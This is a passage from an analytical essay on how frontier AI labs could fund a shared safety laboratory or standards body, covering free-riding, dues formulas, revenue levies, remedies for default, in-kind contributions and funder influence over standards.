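The match also has to depend on what each lab pays. A fixed grant of $300 million to the shared laboratory would be worth $150 million to Lab A whether or not Lab A paid anything, so Lab A would be as tempted to withhold its payment as it would be without the grant.

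The labs could also deny the results to anyone who hasn't paid, as MCC did with firms that skipped a research programme. If Lab A would get nothing without paying, it would pay, because it gains $50 million by doing so.

It works badly for safety research, because part of each lab's benefit comes from its rivals using the results. If Lab A's model helps somebody attack a hospital, the customers and regulators of Labs B and C will react too. Suppose that of the 50 cents, each lab gets 30 from using the research itself and 10 from its use by each of the other two. Labs B and C pay $100 million each and shut Lab A out:

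- Lab A still gets 20 cents for each of the 200 million dollars, or $40 million, because its rivals' models are safer. It would gain only $10 million more by paying.
- Labs B and C now get 40 cents per dollar instead of 50, so each loses $20 million. If they gave Lab A the results for nothing, each would break even.

Exclusion therefore hardly hurts Lab A, and Lab A can see in advance that the two labs that made the threat would be better off backing down.

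*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Meta opposed a standards body. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found one anyway and publish its tests, Meta could end up in Lab A's position, able to use the tests without paying for them.

A shared laboratory could publish its safety methods and reserve other benefits for its members, such as early access, help with installing the tools, or a say in the next project. In the example, these benefits would have to be worth more than $50 million a year to each lab, and early access to a test seems unlikely to be worth that much.

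### What each funding rule lets a member avoid

| Rule | How a member can pay less |
| --- | --- |
| Flat dues | Leave when its commitment ends |
| Percentage of revenue, with a floor and a cap | Report less revenue, or grow past the cap |
| Project subscriptions | Drop any project that others will fund or that it dislikes |
| Capital calls | Vote against the budget behind the call, or refuse to pay |
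| Endowment paid in advance | Refuse at the start; after that, nothing is due |
| Levy on computing | Use computers that the levy doesn't cover, or lobby for a lower rate |

Flat dues are simple and hard to avoid, but they must be low enough for the smallest member to afford, which keeps the total budget small, as at the Frontier Model Forum. Subscriptions to individual projects are the easiest to escape, as MCC found, because a lab can stop paying for a project without leaving the organization. They are also the worst way to fund research that could embarrass members, since a lab would not subscribe to a study of its own accidents.

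Capital calls suit large purchases whose dates are uncertain, such as a computing cluster. The owners can afford to pay. Anthropic, for example, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But if the owners also approve each year's budget, an owner that has lost interest can underfund the laboratory without breaking its promise to pay, by voting for a small budget.

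An endowment avoids later defaults because the labs pay up front. To spend $300 million a year indefinitely at a return of 4%, the laboratory would need $7.5 billion, or $2.5 billion from each of three labs. This is less far-fetched than it would have been a few years ago. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Its contribution to the endowment would be about 3% of that. Nolan notes that the company took $2 billion in charges in one quarter for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity.

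With an endowment, the labs are still tempted to free-ride, but only on the day of payment, when each would like the other two to go first. To address this, the founders can pay into an escrow account, which an outside agent holds and releases only when all three deposits have arrived. If one lab refuses to pay, the shared laboratory isn't funded, so that lab can't benefit from its rivals' money.

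The drawback is that nobody can take the money back if the laboratory turns out to be bad. Honeywell disliked MCC's subscriptions and would have liked this even less. A deposit that covers five years, with a fixed amount released each year, would give researchers time to finish something but still require the laboratory to ask for more money eventually.

### One per cent of revenue

SEMATECH charged its members 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million. The table applies that rule to the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, with annual revenue estimated as four times their revenue for July to September 2026. The revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

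| Company | Yearly revenue at that rate | 1%, no cap | 1%, capped at $15 million | Capped payment as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $400 million | $15 million | 0.04% |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $680 million | $15 million | 0.02% |
| Google, counting only its cloud business | $123 billion | $1.23 billion | $15 million | 0.01% |
| Google's parent Alphabet, counting everything | $510 billion | $5.1 billion | $15 million | 0.003% |

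If only Google's cloud business counts, the three would pay $2.3 billion a year without the cap and $45 million with it. The cap applies to sales above $1.5 billion, an amount Anthropic now makes in about eight days. Above that level, a company's payment doesn't rise with its sales, so the rule is in effect a flat fee.

Neither amount looks right. At Thomas's rate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, $45 million would pay for 45 of them and leave no money for computers. A new laboratory could hardly spend $2.3 billion a year well. Agreeing on a budget first and then dividing it would be more sensible.

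Suppose the budget is $300 million and the labs divide it by revenue, again counting only Google's cloud business. The rate is 0.13%:

| Company | Pays | Gains at 50 cents per dollar | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $52 million | $150 million | $98 million |
| Anthropic | $88 million | $150 million | $62 million |
| Google | $160 million | $150 million | −$10 million |

Without a cap, Google would be better off with no laboratory. A revenue rule therefore needs a cap based on what the research is worth to the largest payer, which is $150 million here. The cap could be higher if safety research is worth more to a company with more customers.

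The word "revenue" also needs a definition, because the labs count it differently. Anthropic records the full price of some sales made through cloud providers, while OpenAI records only its share of some such sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Semafor reports that OpenAI's share is 20 cents on a $1 sale. If each company's customers spent $10 billion through such sales, Anthropic would owe $100 million under an uncapped 1% rule and OpenAI would owe $20 million. The founders could avoid this difference by basing the charge on what customers pay, regardless of who collects the money.

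The dues also depend on which period's sales are used. Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Using that figure would add $130 million to its bill in the table. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI nearly 20% below its own quarterly projections. A laboratory that had planned its hiring around those projections would now be short of money. Dues based on the previous year's audited sales would be steadier, and an outside accountant could collect the figures so that rivals never saw them.

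A charge based on revenue would also fall on labs that are losing money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and a charge of 1% of that quarter's revenue would have made the loss 30% larger. Still, a charge based on profit would be far easier to escape, because a lab that spends all its revenue on computing has no profit to charge.

### When a lab stops paying

A default is a failure to pay money that a member has promised. The body's legal form determines what it can do next.

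| Form | Main remedies | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jointly owned corporation | Sue for the unpaid price of the shares, or sell them | A lab that has paid for its shares in full owes nothing more |
| LLC | Whatever the owners' agreement provides, including interest, lost votes, dilution and forfeiture | A stake that pays no profits may not be worth much |
| Nonprofit association | Sue for promised dues, charge interest, suspend, expel | Expulsion doesn't hurt a member that wants to leave |
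| Chartered body | Fines, loss of the right to operate, a levy that the law makes compulsory | Only legislators can create these powers |

Delaware lets a corporation issue shares that the buyer pays for in stages. Each lab could buy $500 million of shares, pay $100 million up front, and owe the rest when the directors called for it. If a lab then refused to pay, the directors could sue it or sell enough of its shares to cover the debt, though they might struggle to find a buyer for shares in a safety laboratory.

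An LLC has the widest choice, because Delaware law expressly lets the owners agree on penalties for a missed contribution, up to the loss of the whole stake. The usual penalty is dilution, in which the other owners cover the missing money and their shares grow. Suppose three labs have each put in $100 million and the board calls for another $30 million from each. Lab C refuses, and Labs A and B cover its part equally. They have now paid $145 million each out of $390 million:

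| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| Lab B | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| Lab C | 33.3% | 25.6% |

By defaulting, Lab C has saved $30 million and may have lost nothing it cares about. The shared laboratory pays no profits, so a smaller share doesn't reduce Lab C's income. Lab C also keeps all its voting power under a simple majority rule, and becomes powerless only if motions need two-thirds. If the labs have equal votes on major decisions whatever their shares, dilution doesn't affect those votes either. A shared laboratory should therefore suspend a defaulting owner's votes rather than rely on dilution.

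Interest addresses late payment but does little to deter a lab from never paying. At 8%, a lab that withheld $100 million for a year would owe an extra $8 million, far less than the $50 million it would gain by not paying at all.

An association has no shares, so it can't penalize a member that doesn't pay by diluting its stake. It can suspend the member's votes and access to the private results, then expel the member if it still won't pay. A lab that has decided to leave will see expulsion as a way to avoid its remaining dues, so the membership agreement should keep an expelled member liable for all unpaid dues for the full term. The association can then sue for them as an ordinary debt.

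Courts generally won't enforce a contract penalty that is out of proportion to the loss. In the example, one lab's missing $100 million costs each of the other two $50 million, so a charge of $60 million should be defensible if the founders write that reasoning down when they sign. Antitrust law also limits expulsion. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a member, but it left room for a stricter approach where the group controls something that rivals need to compete. If customers or governments came to insist on the laboratory's tests, an expelled lab might have a good case.

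Whatever legal form they choose, the founders can avoid most lawsuits by asking for security in advance. Each lab could give the shared laboratory a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay next year's contribution if the lab doesn't. The shared laboratory would then collect from the bank, and the bank would have to recover the money from the lab. A letter of credit costs a rich company very little.

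A charter can provide stronger enforcement. FINRA, for example, can suspend a firm that ignores a bill, after giving it about three weeks' notice. A lab with Anthropic's sales takes in $100 million in about thirteen hours, so even a short suspension would cost it more than its dues. Because dues are so small relative to sales, large labs probably won't often default just to save money. They are more likely to stop paying because they dislike the research or the other members.

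### Staff, computing time and access

A lab can pay all the cash it owes and still free-ride by sending mediocre staff, old computers or a model that its rivals have already studied.

The simplest way to handle lent staff is to give labs no credit for them. Each lab pays its full dues in cash, and the shared laboratory pays for the people it borrows, as SEMATECH did with its members' engineers. If the laboratory instead credited each researcher at Thomas's $1 million, a lab could cover $20 million of its dues by lending 20 people it could easily spare. The laboratory has a reason to turn such people down when it has to pay for them itself.

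The market price of computing time depends on the length of the contract. Anthropic told investors that computing power under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, Nolan reports. If a lab pays $2 an hour for a chip on a long contract and the short-term price is $3, it can contribute 10 million hours that cost it $20 million and claim to have given $30 million. The agreement could credit the lab's own cost or the market price, whichever is lower, and have an outside auditor check both.

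The owners should also record a dollar value for each promise of computing time. Under Delaware's LLC Act, if an owner doesn't deliver property or services it has promised, the company can normally demand the recorded value of the missing part in cash. Without a recorded value, the company and the owner would first have to argue about what the missing computing time was worth.

Access to unreleased models has no market price, and the research body can't buy a substitute. If labs could pay extra cash instead of giving access, those with the most to hide would probably do so. Giving access should therefore be a condition of membership and should not reduce a lab's dues. The access clause also needs verifiable terms, such as the number of queries per day and how soon the lab must restore a broken connection.

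Fines are a weak way to enforce access. A fine of $2 million for each week without access would reach $100 million after fifty weeks, equal to a full year's dues in the example. But Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week, and a lab of that size might willingly pay the fine to keep researchers away from a model until after its launch. It would probably mind a public notice more. The agreement could let the shared laboratory announce, without a vote of its owners, that a named lab had withheld a model.

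### Tying money to access

Nguyen and colleagues propose that labs commit funding for several years and pair it with access to their models, including those they use only internally, so that neither could be "quietly withdrawn".

If the promises to pay and to provide access were separate, a lab could avoid an embarrassing study by letting its researchers' accounts expire while it kept paying and calling itself a supporter. Pairing the promises makes a loss of access a breach of the whole agreement that everyone can see.

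However, the paired agreement doesn't make labs less tempted to leave entirely. Giving access takes engineers' time and risks leaks. If that costs a lab $20 million a year, a lab that pays its dues gains $30 million instead of $50 million, while a lab that leaves still gains $100 million from the others' research. The gain from leaving therefore rises from $50 million to $70 million, so the paired agreement needs a larger exit penalty than an agreement about money alone. Nguyen and colleagues don't propose one.

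### Whose money writes the standards

A payer without a vote can still influence research by making it known that next year's payment depends on this year's results. The threat grows with the payer's share of the budget. If the three labs pay equally, each can threaten to withhold a third of it. Under the uncapped 1% rule, Google would supply 53% of the money if only its cloud business counted and 83% if all its businesses did.

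Nguyen and colleagues already separate standards, tools and testing, and they would deal with this by separating the funding too. Only "neutral, non-industry money" would pay for the standards, which they call specifications. AI companies would pay for the shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds common AI benchmarks. The companies could also lend engineers to build the tools. Protected funding would cover tests of privacy and other rights, which labs might otherwise neglect.

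The costs make this division fairly practical. Thirty people writing standards at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which foundations or a government could afford, while the tools need computers and expensive engineers. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral money would come from. The AI Safety Fund's philanthropic donors are obvious candidates, though the whole fund has raised less than $15 million, including the labs' contributions. Government money is also risky, as Natcast found.

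If the labs pay for the tools, they can also weaken the standards by declining to fund a tool that measures something they would rather not know. A standard that requires that measurement is useless until somebody else builds the tool. A long commitment to the whole tools budget, with no right to choose individual projects, would limit this influence.

Thomas takes the opposite approach and would have industry pay for everything through a levy required by law. His regulator would collect the levy from companies that provide computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. The regulator would set its own budget and the government supervisor would approve it. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a percentage of spending on computing.

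A small levy would be enough. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year, nearly all of it for computing and related infrastructure. If the levy covered all of this spending, a rate of 0.1% would raise about $108 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than its $100 million share in the example. Foreign companies and developers of open-weight models would also pay whenever they used American data centres, so a lab couldn't free-ride by refusing to join.

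The levy would best prevent free-riding if it covered every large computer. A levy only on rented computing would miss the machines that a lab owns. Alphabet's capital investments reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and Google uses many of its own machines itself. Much of Anthropic's committed spending is for Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. Congress would have to charge for internal use as well, as SEMATECH did when it counted the chips that members sold to their own divisions. Otherwise the levy would fall mainly on smaller developers that rent.

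By Nguyen and colleagues' standard, the levy would still count as industry money and couldn't fund specifications. That rule seems too strict. A lab legally required to pay the levy can't threaten to withhold it, so the money gives the lab little power even though it comes from the lab's computing bill. The supervisor that approves the budget would have more power, which a hostile administration could try to use. The legal minimum would limit the damage if Congress set it high enough to keep the staff.

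Labs can't copy this design by contract. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to add the same surcharge to their customers' computing bills, a court could treat the agreement as price-fixing, even if the money went to a good cause.

Both plans would also let companies lend staff, which gives the companies influence that funding rules can't remove. Thomas would have members lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. If four of the six people who understand a test come from one lab, that lab can shape the test without threatening to withhold money. Limiting the number of people from any one company on each project would help, as would putting a permanent employee in charge of each project.
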